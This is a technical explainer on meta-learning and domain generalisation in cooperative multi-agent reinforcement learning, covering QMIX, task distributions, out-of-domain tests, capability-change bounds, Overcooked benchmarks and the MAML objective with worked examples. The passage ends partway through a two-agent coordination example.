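# Meta-learning and domain generalisation in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: MAML, MLDG and sequential MLDG

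## Cooperative teams, task distributions and learning to learn

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL), several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. The agents might be warehouse robots fetching shelves, or the units on one side of a battle in a strategy game. Researchers usually train such a team on one fixed game, and the team often fails after a small change, such as an extra agent, a different partner or a larger map. Two training methods borrowed from research on single learners address this weakness. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) gives the team a starting policy that it can adapt in a few gradient steps. Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which also has a sequential version (S-MLDG), prepares the team for tasks where it gets no chance to adapt. Both methods add a training objective to an ordinary learning algorithm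 and network, called the backbone.

### The cooperative problem

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard formal model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step the game has a true state $s$. Agent $a$ receives only its own local observation and chooses an action $u^a$ based on $\tau^a$, its history of observations and actions. The $n$ agents' actions form the joint action $\mathbf{u}$. The game then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$, and the whole team receives a single reward $r(s, \mathbf{u})$. The team aims for a high expected return, where the return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A task is one complete game of this kind,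 with its agents, dynamics, observations and reward.

One obvious approach is to have a single controller choose the joint action for the whole team, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (five agents with ten actions each already have 100,000), and the controller would need access to every agent's observations. Another is to have each agent learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing and the usual guarantee that learning converges no longer holds. Rashid and colleagues still call independent learning a "surprisingly strong baseline" in practice.

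Most work uses a compromise, centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the dominant paradigm in cooperative MARL. They also point out that these methods typically assume a fixed set of agents and often perform poorly when the population changes at deployment.

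QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues developed, shows how the compromise works. Each agent has a recurrent network that outputs a value $Q_a(\tau^a, u^a)$ for each of its own actions. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one joint value $Q_{tot}$, an estimate of the team's return. The mixing weights are never negative, so $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_a \ge 0$: when an agent's own value rises, the joint value never falls. If every agent simply picks its own highest-valued action, the resulting joint action therefore also has the highest $Q_{tot}$, and nobody has to search through 100,000 combinations. Small auxiliary networks generate the mixing weights from the full state $s$, which is available only in training; the mixing network can go once training ends. To learn, the team plays episodes with some random exploration and stores them in a replay buffer.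 The algorithm then draws a random batch of $b$ stored transitions and reduces the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{b} \left( y_i - Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}_i, \mathbf{u}_i, s_i; \theta) \right)^2, \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}_i', \mathbf{u}', s_i'; \theta^-).$$

Suppose a move earned a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the best joint value at the next step is 10. The target $y$ is then $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. If the network currently values the move at 7, the gradient update pushes $Q_{tot}$ upwards. The gradient also passes back through the mixing network to update every agent's network. The loss is "bootstrapped" because the target contains an estimate by the same kind of network. Training towards an estimate that changes with every update is unstable, so the target uses a separate network with parameters $\theta^-$. *Weighted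 QMIX* (2020) describes these parameters as a periodic copy of $\theta$ in its summary of the method.

The restriction on the mixing weights limits which payoffs QMIX can represent. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 0 for AA, 1 for AB or BA, and 8 for BB. QMIX can represent these values, but an older method that adds up the agents' values cannot, because a sum would require the payoffs for AA and BB to have the same total as those for AB and BA. If the payoff for AA rises to 2, the best reply to A is A and the best reply to B is B. QMIX can no longer represent the game either, because each agent's ranking of its own actions now depends on what the other agent does. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that QMIX cannot approximate the true joint value accurately in every problem. When a QMIX team does badly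 on a new task, the cause may therefore be QMIX itself and have little to do with the objective that researchers added to it.

### Why a team overfits to its task

Training on one task doesn't reward a team for learning anything the task doesn't require. If the delivery point never moves, memorising its coordinates works as well as looking for it. In *Task Generalisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer (2022) tested this with a small experiment in which robots move through a grid-shaped warehouse, pick up requested shelves and deliver them. The robots trained for 50 million time steps as independent learners, without QMIX. They were then tested, with no further training, in warehouses whose blocks of shelves ranged from 2 to 15 units high.

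Robots that observed their absolute coordinates and had trained only on warehouses of height 8 could not generalise at all, because other warehouses had coordinates they had never seen. Robots that saw only an image of their immediate surroundings did much better, even when trained on that one height. Training on heights from 3 to 10 helped both kinds of robot in warehouses that varied about as much as the training set did. When Schäfer tested a larger warehouse with a different layout, robots got stuck and no team delivered more than a few shelves.

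Schäfer let the robots continue training in the large warehouse. After about 20 million further steps, they earned clearly higher returns than robots that had trained only there. They had therefore learned something reusable in the small warehouses, but adaptation that takes 20 million steps is not quick. These results are preliminary and come from a three-page paper, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

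Teams also have a problem that single agents mostly avoid, which *FLICKERFUSION* (Koh, Oh et al., 2024) traces to the size of the input. A plain feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs, but each extra agent or obstacle makes the observation longer, so the network needs new, untrained weights. Attention networks can process a variable number of entities and reuse what they learned about entities of the same type. However, they have not been trained to weigh the larger number of entities against each other, and in the paper's example their reward still drops sharply.

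### Training on many tasks

The natural remedy is to train on more than one task. The designer assumes a distribution of tasks $p(M)$ and draws training tasks from it. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game whose track varies in slipperiness. Each degree of slipperiness is a task with its own dynamics, but steering, braking and reading the track carry over between tasks. By convention, the tasks in such a family share their observation and action spaces and differ in dynamics, reward or starting state, though Hoppmann and Scholz say that theory does not require this. Changing the team size breaks the convention because it changes what each agent observes and how many actions make up a joint action.

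The simplest way to use the task distribution is pooled training, which mixes all the available tasks together and trains one set of parameters $\theta$ to minimise the summed loss $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$. It is the baseline that any more complex objective must beat. Schäfer's runs on heights 3 to 10 used pooled training. Hoppmann and Scholz discuss a related method, multi-task learning, in which each task typically gets its own output layer and the final test uses the same tasks as the training. Separate output layers are no use to a team that will face new tasks, so a single shared policy has to serve for all tasks.

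Meta-learning adds a second level. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the policy to one task, using experience from that task. The outer loop looks at how well the adapted policy then performs, across many tasks, and changes the shared parameters so that the next round of adaptation goes better. In gradient-based methods each pass consists of an inner step, a trial update on one task or group of tasks, and an outer step, an update to the shared parameters that takes the trial update's effect into account. In slightly simplified notation the outer loop maximises

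$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)} \left[ \sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G_k \right],$$

where $G_k$ is the return in episode $k$ on task $M$, counting from zero, and $H$ is the number of episodes that the agent gets on each task. The first $K$ episodes are free practice. With $K = 1$ and $H = 2$, for instance, the agent plays one episode, adapts, and plays a second, and only the second counts.

Meta-learning lets an agent learn a new task faster. Beck and colleagues use a toy problem in which an agent must find an unknown goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. A meta-trained agent can find it within a handful of episodes, while a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. However, meta-training needs much more data than ordinary training, and it fits the learning procedure itself to the training tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz call it meta-overfitting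 when adaptation works very well on the training tasks but the benefit doesn't transfer, even to other tasks from the same distribution.

The extra level may not always be worth having. Beck and colleagues cite work on methods that learn a starting point, which found that with few tasks, or little data for each inner step, it may be better to take no inner steps during training and fine-tune only at test time. This amounts to pooled training followed by fine-tuning, so a comparison that omits that baseline is weak evidence of whether meta-learning helped.

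### Two tests on a new task

Researchers can score a policy on an unseen task in two ways. In few-shot adaptation, they may first update the policy on a small amount of experience from that task. In zero-shot generalisation, they score it without any update.

MAML is designed for few-shot adaptation. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), where they stated the goal for reinforcement learning as acquiring a policy for a new test task from only a small amount of experience in it. MLDG is designed for zero-shot generalisation. It also takes inner steps, but only during training, to simulate a change of domain. A domain is a group of tasks that share a feature, such as a range of team sizes. In Koh and colleagues' zero-shot setting, a team that has trained against at most four adversaries may face five or more without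 further training.

Beck and colleagues note that the outer loop in MAML typically counts only the returns of the last policy produced by the inner steps. The objective therefore doesn't directly reward the starting policy for playing well before its first update. If a MAML policy scores poorly on a new task before any update, that doesn't show that MAML adapts badly. It is also a mistake to credit a method with zero-shot ability when its score was measured after an update.

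Setting $K = 0$ in the formula above means that every episode counts, including the first. It does not imply zero-shot generalisation, because the agent may still adapt between episodes. Schäfer's 20 million steps of further training fit neither test, since they amount to a second round of ordinary training from a better starting point.

### Changing the weights or changing the memory

Gradient-based meta-learning, which includes MAML, adapts a network by updating its weights with gradient steps on the new task. Memory-based meta-learning keeps the weights fixed and adapts through the network's memory.

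The standard early example is RL², in which the policy is a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from each time step to the next. The network receives its own past actions and rewards along with the current state, so the hidden state accumulates information about which task the agent is facing. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the weights across many tasks. On a new task the weights stay fixed, but the agent's behaviour changes as the hidden state changes. QMIX agents are also recurrent, but according to Hoppmann and Scholz, the main difference is when the hidden state resets. RL² preserves it across all the episodes that the agent plays on one task, so the agent can use information from the first episode in the second. Two practice episodes therefore give an RL² agent few-shot adaptation without changing its weights.

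Gradient-based and memory-based meta-learners tend to fail in different ways. Beck and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that must learn which surfaces are hot. A gradient-based robot may touch the stove several times before it has enough data for a useful update, while a memory-based robot can stop after one touch. But a memory-based robot that never saw a stove in training will probably not learn to cook on one, and a gradient-based robot could, given enough data. Gradient-based methods also fit poorly with QMIX. Their inner steps normally use policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, whereas QMIX learns values. Beck and colleagues warn that value-based updates generally need many more steps to spread information about reward through the estimates.

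The two surveys differ on which family of methods generalises better outside the training distribution. Beck and colleagues place MAML near the best-generalising end of the spectrum because its inner loop is a general learning algorithm that keeps improving on almost any task. Hoppmann and Scholz list weak out-of-distribution performance among the drawbacks of gradient-based methods. They cite a test in which a simulated running robot must match a target speed. With targets outside the training range, MAML scored around −400 to −500, RL² about −150, and TrMRL, which uses a transformer as its memory, about −100 (higher is better).

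Part of the disagreement arises because Beck and colleagues describe a learner's eventual performance, given enough data, while the robot scores describe the first few episodes. The early episodes matter more for a team with a small budget on the new task, which favours Hoppmann and Scholz's reading. Their figures need some caution, though, because they come from the paper that introduced TrMRL and concern a single agent.

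As of 2026, Hoppmann and Scholz consider transformer-based agents the leading approach. They report that these agents adapt very fast and do particularly well out of distribution, but need vast amounts of data and computing power and do worse when they are very unsure which task they face. Older recurrent agents such as RL² tend to stop improving early and are sensitive to design choices. In the survey, the state of the art is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, first published in 2023, which reaches human-like few-shot and zero-shot performance in a large space of simulated 3D tasks. In the tasks that involve several agents, the agents visibly divided the labour. Adaptive Agent's gains depended on scaling everything together, as a bigger model overfitted unless the pool of training tasks was also big enough.

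Gradient-based methods remain useful at smaller scales. They are easy to implement, open-source code is plentiful, and Hoppmann and Scholz still recommend them as a first choice where data are scarce, as in medicine. Many applications also run on small devices and cover a narrow range of tasks, so they do not need a large generalist agent.

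## What changes between the training tasks and the test tasks

A test task may have more agents than any training task, a teammate with different abilities or habits, a different map, or a different goal. Some of these changes alter the size of the input to each agent's network, some alter the game itself, and some alter only how the other players behave. A method that handles one change may not help with another. For instance, a network that accepts any number of entities does not help an agent whose new partner always tries to use the same doorway. Hu and colleagues therefore match different methods to different gaps between tasks.

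### The kinds of change a team may meet

Koh and colleagues use a pursuit game called Tag, in which the agents must avoid adversaries that chase the nearest agent. Each agent observes six numbers for every agent and adversary (two each for type, position and velocity) and five more for its own last action. Four agents and four adversaries give 8 × 6 + 5 = 53 numbers, and five of each give 65. Each extra agent or adversary therefore adds six numbers to the input. It also changes the game, because there is one more adversary to avoid or one more agent whose action affects the outcome.

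A change in a teammate's abilities can change the task without changing the size of the input. Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues tested this in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), using four predators hunting four prey on a small grid. Each predator has a strength and each prey has a health level. To catch a prey with health 5, the attacking predators need a combined strength of at least 5; otherwise the whole team receives a penalty. Predators with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 2 can catch it together, but the same attack fails if another predator of strength 1 replaces the strongest one.

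A test task can keep the same input and rules but introduce an unfamiliar partner. *MetaMind* (2026), a study of StarCraft teams, replaces one member of a fully trained team with a model from a separately trained population. The newcomer may be competent and still do the wrong thing for this team, because separate training runs can produce different conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found an example in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. They compared separately trained agents in the same position, holding an onion just below a pot. Some preferred to move up and use the pot, while others preferred to move left.

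From one agent's point of view, though, a new partner does amount to a new game. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, write the dynamics that agent $i$ experiences as

$$P_{\pi^{-i}}(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}) \, \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid o^{-i}),$$

where $\pi^{-i}$ is the partner's policy, $a^{-i}$ its action and $o^{-i}$ its observation. The formula averages the game's real dynamics over whatever the partner might do. A different partner gives a different average, so methods for coping with new dynamics can in principle cope with new partners too. This works only while the partner's policy stays fixed.

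A new kitchen layout changes the game, but whether it changes the input size depends on the encoding. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024), Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues pad every kitchen to the same maximum height and width, so the input size is the same for every layout. Zhang, Liang and colleagues treat a new kitchen as a new starting state under unchanged rules, since the positions of the walls and pots are part of the state. A slippery floor would change the rules, because it would change what happens when a cook tries to move.

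The reward can change while everything else stays the same. OvercookedV2, the version of the game that Jing and colleagues use, changes the target recipe after each successful delivery and penalises wrong deliveries, so a soup that earns points at one moment may lose them at the next. If the agents can observe the current recipe, they can learn to follow it, and only a recipe that did not appear in training poses a new problem. If they can't observe it, they have to work out which recipe is wanted by trial and error.

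### A definition based on counting entities

Koh and colleagues give a precise definition for changes in the number of entities. Let $n_\ell(t)$ be the number of entities of type $\ell$ at time $t$. A domain is a pair of bounds for each type, $L_\ell$ and $U_\ell$, such that

$$L_\ell \le n_\ell(t) \le U_\ell \quad \text{throughout every episode.}$$

A test is out-of-domain if, for at least one type $\ell$, the smallest number of that type in the test is larger than the largest number in training ($L_\ell^{\text{test}} > U_\ell^{\text{train}}$).

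In Tag, a training episode starts with one to three agents and one to three adversaries, and one more of each enters during the episode. The training bounds are therefore 1 and 4 for both types. One test starts with five of each and adds one or two agents, so its bounds are 5 and 7 for agents and exactly 5 for adversaries. Another test adds one or two adversaries instead. Both tests are out-of-domain from the first time step because they start with more than the training maximum of four of each type.

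Testing with five to seven agents after training with one to four is extrapolation, because the team has trained only at smaller sizes. Testing with three agents after training with two and four would be interpolation, because the team has trained at both smaller and larger sizes. When a team has to extrapolate, a strategy that works at every training size can still fail in the test. For example, the agents might learn to run to separate corners of the square arena, which works for up to four agents but leaves a fifth without a corner.

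The definition requires only one type to exceed its training bound. In another of Koh and colleagues' games, the numbers of landmarks stay within the training range while the numbers of agents and adversaries rise above it. It also leaves out some difficult tests:

- If training uses four to six agents and the test uses two, the test does not count as out-of-domain, because the definition covers only increases.
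- If training uses one to four agents and the test uses three to seven, the ranges overlap, so the test doesn't count either, although many of its episodes have more agents than the team has ever seen.
- A new combination of familiar types may not count, because the definition treats each type separately.

Koh and colleagues report that existing methods also do worse when entities enter in the middle of an episode, even if the total number of entities stays between one and four.

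### How much a change in ability can matter

In the predator example, a small change in one agent's strength can determine whether an attack succeeds. Mahajan and colleagues also worked out conditions under which small changes have only small effects.

They give each agent $i$ a capability vector $c_i$ with $d$ entries, one for each ability. The entries are not negative and sum to 1. Each agent also has an influence weight $a_i$, and the weights sum to 1 across the team. The main assumption is that the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in the capabilities:

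$$R(s) = \sum_i a_i \langle c_i, W_R s \rangle, \qquad P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_i a_i \langle c_i, W_P(s', s, \mathbf{u}) \rangle.$$

Here $W_R$ and $W_P$ are fixed properties of the environment that describe the reward and the next-state probabilities for each ability. The team's game is a weighted average of them. For simplicity, the analysis assumes that every agent can observe the full state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

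Now replace agent $i$ with a newcomer that has the same influence weight, and suppose that no entry of the capability vector changes by more than $\epsilon_C$. Let $V^*$ be the optimal value, the expected return of the best possible policy for a given team. Then

$$\left| V^*_{\text{new}} - V^*_{\text{old}} \right| \le \frac{(s_{max} + \gamma d V_{mid}) \, a_i \, \epsilon_C}{\gamma (1 - \gamma)}.$$

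The constant $s_{max}$ is the largest value of $\lVert W_R s \rVert_1$ over all states, and $V_{mid}$ is half the highest optimal value of any state. The substitution can change the best achievable return by at most a constant times the product of the agent's influence and the largest change in any of its abilities.

The proof follows the change through the game:

1. Only agent $i$ differs, so the team's weighted average capability moves by at most $a_i \epsilon_C$ in any entry.
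2. The reward in any state therefore changes by at most $s_{max} a_i \epsilon_C$.
3. The next-state probabilities change by at most $d a_i \epsilon_C$ in total. Future values lie between 0 and $2V_{mid}$, so no value is further than $V_{mid}$ from the midpoint. The changes in probability sum to zero, which means that they alter the expected future value by at most $V_{mid}$ times their total size.
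4. Both effects recur at every step. Adding them up with discounting gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining $1/\gamma$ comes from a dummy starting state that the authors add to complete the proof.

In a team of four equally influential agents with two abilities each, replacing an agent whose capabilities are (0.6, 0.4) with one whose capabilities are (0.5, 0.5) gives $a_i = 0.25$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, no return can exceed 10, so $V_{mid}$ is at most 5. With $s_{max} = 1$, the bound is $10 \times 0.025 / 0.09$, or about 2.8. This rules out a drop from 10 to 0, but it is not tight. A capability change of 0.4 would give a bound of about 11, which rules out nothing because it exceeds any possible return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even the original substitution gives a bound of about 250, although no return can exceed 100. For long games, the result is more useful for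 showing which quantities matter than for predicting a score.

A weaker team may score less even if it plays perfectly, so a change in optimal value is also different from a failure to generalise. Mahajan and colleagues' second bound concerns generalisation. If the new team reuses the old team's best policy, it loses at most twice the amount above compared with its own best policy. They extend this to a policy that always plays optimally for the closest team in the training distribution, whose loss on an unseen team is at most proportional to the distance between the two teams. In a small fruit-gathering game with QMIX agents, the measured differences stayed within the bounds, and the bound on policy reuse was fairly tight.

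The linear assumption is strong. When an agent joins, the model scales down every other agent's influence, so a newcomer whose capabilities match the team's average changes nothing. This describes Tag poorly, because an extra agent gives the adversaries another target. If the game is only approximately linear, the bound gains an extra term that remains even when the two teams are identical. If rewards depend on products of up to $k$ capabilities, the bound on how much one substitution can change the reward grows in proportion to $k2^k$. This is only an upper limit, and the actual change may be smaller, but rewards can still change abruptly, as they do with the prey that needs a total strength of 5.

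Mahajan and colleagues' experiments suggest that new combinations of familiar agents are easier to handle than new kinds of agent. In the predator game, QMIX did better on new combinations when agents could observe their teammates' strengths. When the test also included strengths absent from training, agents with this information did slightly worse than agents without it. StarCraft was harder. In its most difficult version, teams of ten trained with at most two types of unit and were tested with all three. Win rates were low, and knowing teammates' types helped little. Every unit type had appeared in training, so a test like this need not be out-of-domain by the entity-count definition.

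### Games that differ in population

Attention can turn observations of any number of agents into a fixed-length input, but it doesn't determine what the agents should do. *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with population-varying games, which share an environment and roles but differ in the number of agents in each role. Agents in the same role have the same actions and reward function, so swapping two of them makes no difference.

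In one environment, agents gather treasure in groups of 3, 6, 12 or 24 during training, and a later test has 48. In another, modelled on Pac-Man, the training games have 4 Pac-Men and 2 ghosts, 6 and 3, or 8 and 4, while a test has 2 Pac-Men and 8 ghosts. This test is out-of-domain because it has twice as many ghosts as any training game. It also has four ghosts per Pac-Man, whereas every training game has two Pac-Men per ghost.

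The best strategy can change with the population. When agents compete to occupy resources, those in a small group should head for the largest resources, while those in a large group do better to keep away from each other. Zhang, Han and colleagues therefore train agents to learn a set of strategies. In each training game, their method makes agents pay attention to different subsets of the other players, including subsets that are not ideal for that game, and trains them to act as well as they can with each subset. The researchers hope that one of these patterns of attention will suit a population the agents have never met. They prove that a large enough set contains a suitable strategy for every test game, under assumptions about how strongly one agent's policy can affect the game, but acknowledge that the required size is impractical.

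Training on several populations also helped within the training games. The agents played only a third or a quarter as many episodes of each game as agents that trained on it alone, and they still did better. However, the games are competitive or mixed, and each agent has its own reward. The authors aim for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The experiments are good evidence that population size changes what agents should do, but weaker evidence about teams that share one reward.

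### New kitchens and new partners together

Ruhdorfer and colleagues designed the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge to change layouts and partners at once. During training, an algorithm generates kitchens with one to 15 walls and one or two of each kind of item. The tests use the five original, hand-designed Overcooked kitchens and 32 others, including mirrored, rotated and squeezed versions of a simple kitchen. The agents get no further training before the test. Each agent first plays with a copy of itself, which isolates the effect of the new layout. In the five original kitchens, it also plays with unfamiliar partners, drawn from populations of 24 agents with low, medium and high skill.

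The authors compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens, training for about 400 million time steps with each. They also trained an "oracle" directly on the five original kitchens to see what the network could achieve. Each delivered soup earns 20 points. The table gives average rewards for the best of the three network designs, with agents playing alongside copies of themselves.

| Training kitchens | Five original kitchens | Transformed kitchens |
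|---|---|---|
| PAIRED: a second learner designs them | 13.12 | 19.9 |
| Domain randomisation: random kitchens | 4.21 | 13.1 |
| PLR: replays selected random kitchens | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL: edits earlier kitchens | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| Oracle: the five test kitchens themselves | 216.76 | not reported |

Even agents trained with the best method delivered less than one soup per episode on average in the original kitchens, while the oracle delivered almost eleven. PAIRED agents delivered at least two soups in only 14.6% of episodes. The oracle's score shows that the network can play these kitchens well, so the problem lies in what the agents learned from the generated kitchens. About a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to solve, and many others required long, inefficient routes. The agents did worst in test kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between items.

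The ranking of training methods can also depend heavily on the choice of network. With a more conventional network, PAIRED scored only 0.52 and fell behind domain randomisation.

Performance fell further with unfamiliar partners. When partnered with the skilled populations, the PAIRED agent often did only slightly better than an agent that acted at random. In tests by Jing and colleagues, which vary partners and layouts separately, transformer-based agents that adapt through memory often did worse than random baselines. These experiments show how hard the problem is, but none of them tested whether MAML or MLDG would help.

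More recent results are better, at least on tests closer to the training tasks. Zhang, Liang and colleagues first train a population of agents across many generated kitchens, keeping early, middle and late versions of each agent so that partners vary in skill. They freeze this population and train a new agent with random partners from it in random kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires it to anticipate its partner's actions. The method has no inner step, so it is essentially pooled training on pairs of kitchens and partners, although the agent's recurrent network can adapt through memory.

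In a simple foraging game, agents trained with varied goal locations but no varied partners coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both changed, they earned about half as much as agents trained with both kinds of variety. In Overcooked, the method beat all the earlier methods on the five original kitchens, although it had not trained on them and most of the earlier methods had. It also scored highest with 73 human players in two of the kitchens.

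These results do not mean that the method would solve Ruhdorfer and colleagues' challenge, because a test kitchen can be absent from training and still closely resemble the training kitchens. The method's training kitchens come from a procedure that Jha and colleagues developed for an earlier method. Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that this procedure produces variations on the original kitchens, so it effectively assumes some knowledge of the test. When they retrained the earlier method and tested it on their 32 other kitchens, it averaged only 0.46.

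### What meta-learning needs from the training tasks

A meta-learning objective can prepare a team only for changes that the training tasks contain in some form. Having many tasks helps. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) cites results from CoinRun, a single-agent platform game, in which agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. The same paper points out that generators of multi-agent tasks often mix layouts that require cooperation with layouts where one agent can do everything alone, and that agents tend to choose the non-cooperative option whenever they can. Even thousands of such layouts may therefore give a team little practice in working together.

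The tasks also need labels. MAML adapts to one task at a time, so its episodes have to be grouped by task. MLDG takes an inner step on some source domains and then measures the loss on others, so the designer has to sort the tasks into domains. If the designer splits a mixed pool at random, both halves contain the same range of team sizes, partners and layouts, and the domain doesn't really change between the inner and outer steps. Useful labels might be the number of agents, the training run that produced a partner, or the width of a kitchen's corridors. If both partners and layouts will change at test, the source domains should differ in both.

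The source domains should differ from each other in a similar way to how the test domain differs from them. If the test in Tag uses teams of five to seven agents, a designer could take the inner step on teams of one and two and hold out teams of three and four, which would train the policy to cope with a larger team. Taking the inner step on teams of two and four and holding out teams of three would only train it to interpolate. With either split, a plain feed-forward network would have untrained weights for the fifth agent.

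## MAML: a starting policy that a team can adapt in a few gradient steps

MAML uses the training tasks to find good starting parameters for learning new tasks. The network is ordinary and adapts to each task by ordinary gradient ascent, so MAML changes only how the starting parameters are evaluated during training. It evaluates them by how well the team performs on each task after a few gradient steps on that task, regardless of how well it performs before those steps.

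### The objective and its gradient

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the team's expected return on task $i$ when it plays with parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla J_i(\theta)$ is the direction in which that return rises fastest, and the inner step moves a short way along it:

$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta).$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the parameters move. MAML looks for the $\theta$ that maximises the average return after the step:

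$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[ J_i(\theta_i') \right] = \mathbb{E}_i\left[ J_i\big(\theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta)\big) \right].$$

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* has the same objective in terms of a loss, which reverses the signs.

Pooled training maximises the average of $J_i(\theta)$ without an inner gradient step, so its objective equals MAML's when $\alpha$ is zero. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon, 2026) proves that the gap between the two objectives is at most proportional to $\alpha$, so MAML with a very small inner step is nearly pooled training. The learners in that paper share a starting policy, but each acts alone in a separate environment, which corresponds to a task here.

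The outer step needs the gradient of $F$. For one task, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla F_i(\theta) = D_i \, \nabla J_i(\theta_i'), \qquad \text{where } D_i = I + \alpha \nabla^2 J_i(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla J_i(\theta_i')$ is the direction in which the adapted parameters should move, and the factor $D_i$ converts it into a direction for the starting parameters. $D_i$ contains the identity matrix $I$ because moving $\theta$ also moves the adapted parameters, and it contains the Hessian $\nabla^2 J_i(\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives, because moving $\theta$ changes the gradient there and therefore the inner step. The outer step averages $\nabla F_i$ over a batch of tasks and moves $\theta$ a short distance in that direction. If the team takes several inner steps, the formula has one such factor for each step.

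### One training round

Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026), in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, apply MAML to nine simulated vehicles, one of which has to merge into a lane that the other eight occupy. The tasks differ in how strongly the other drivers insist on keeping their speed. One training round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of 16 tasks.
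2. In each task, all nine vehicles drive with the current parameters $\theta$. The algorithm uses these episodes to estimate $\nabla J_i(\theta)$ and takes one inner step, which gives $\theta_i'$.
3. The vehicles drive in the same task again, now with $\theta_i'$. These new episodes provide an estimate of $\nabla J_i(\theta_i')$.
4. The algorithm averages the second set of gradients over the 16 tasks, updates $\theta$ and throws the adapted parameters away.

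Yan and colleagues give each vehicle its own reward, designed so that a single function, called a potential, captures every vehicle's incentives. Their algorithm seeks to maximise this potential. A team with one shared reward can maximise its shared return directly.

The second set of episodes is necessary because the outer step depends on how the adapted team performs. The episodes from step 2 come from the old policy, which behaves differently and so reaches different situations. Yan and colleagues leave out the second derivatives in step 4. To include them, Beikmohammadi and colleagues collect a third batch of episodes, again under $\theta$, and use it only to estimate the Hessian. If they reused the inner or outer episodes, the errors in the estimates would be correlated and would bias their product. With separate batches, the only remaining bias comes from noise in the inner step, and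 it shrinks in proportion to the number of episodes used for that step.

That noise also matters after training. In one of Beikmohammadi and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent had to navigate to goals it had not seen in training. The learned starting policy had an average return of 1.53 before adaptation. One gradient step estimated from 200 episodes raised this to 1.94, but a step estimated from 20 episodes was too noisy to help. Adapting in a few gradient steps can therefore still require a lot of data.

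Meta-training also used about 90,000 episodes across six training goals, while an agent learning from scratch needed roughly 2,000 to match the meta-trained policy's performance on a new goal before adaptation. Counting episodes alone, the meta-trained policy would have to be used on about 45 new goals to save as many episodes as meta-training used.

### Two agents that must match

A very small game shows how MAML and pooled training can come apart. Two agents each choose A or B. Agent 1 chooses A with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, and these two probabilities are the only parameters. In task 1 the team earns 1 if both choose A. In task 2 it earns 1 if both choose B. The expected returns are

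$$J_1 = pq, \qquad J_2 = (1-p)(1-q).$$

Neither agent can observe which task it is in.

Pooled training maximises the average of the two. The slope of that average with respect to $p$ is $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so if agent 2 favours A even slightly, agent 1 raises the average by choosing A more often. Unless $p + q = 1$ at the start, the agents end at $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$. Either way, the team scores 1 on one task and 0 on the other, an average of 0.5, which is the best any fixed pair of probabilities can do.

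Suppose that the team has settled on $(1,1)$ and faces task 2. The gradient of $J_2$ is $\big(-(1-q), -(1-p)\big)$, which is $(0,0)$ here. If only one agent switches to B, the team still earns nothing, because the other is still choosing A. Both would have to switch together, but neither agent's gradient reflects this, so the team stays at $(1,1)$ however many gradient steps it takes.

From $(0.5, 0.5)$ the team can adapt to either task, though it scores only 0.25 on each before adapting. In task 1 the gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so an inner step of size 0.5 raises both probabilities to 0.75 and the score to $0.75^2 = 0.5625$. A step of size 1 raises both probabilities and the score to 1. In task 2 the same step sizes lower the probabilities to 0.25 and 0, and the scores are the same as in task 1.

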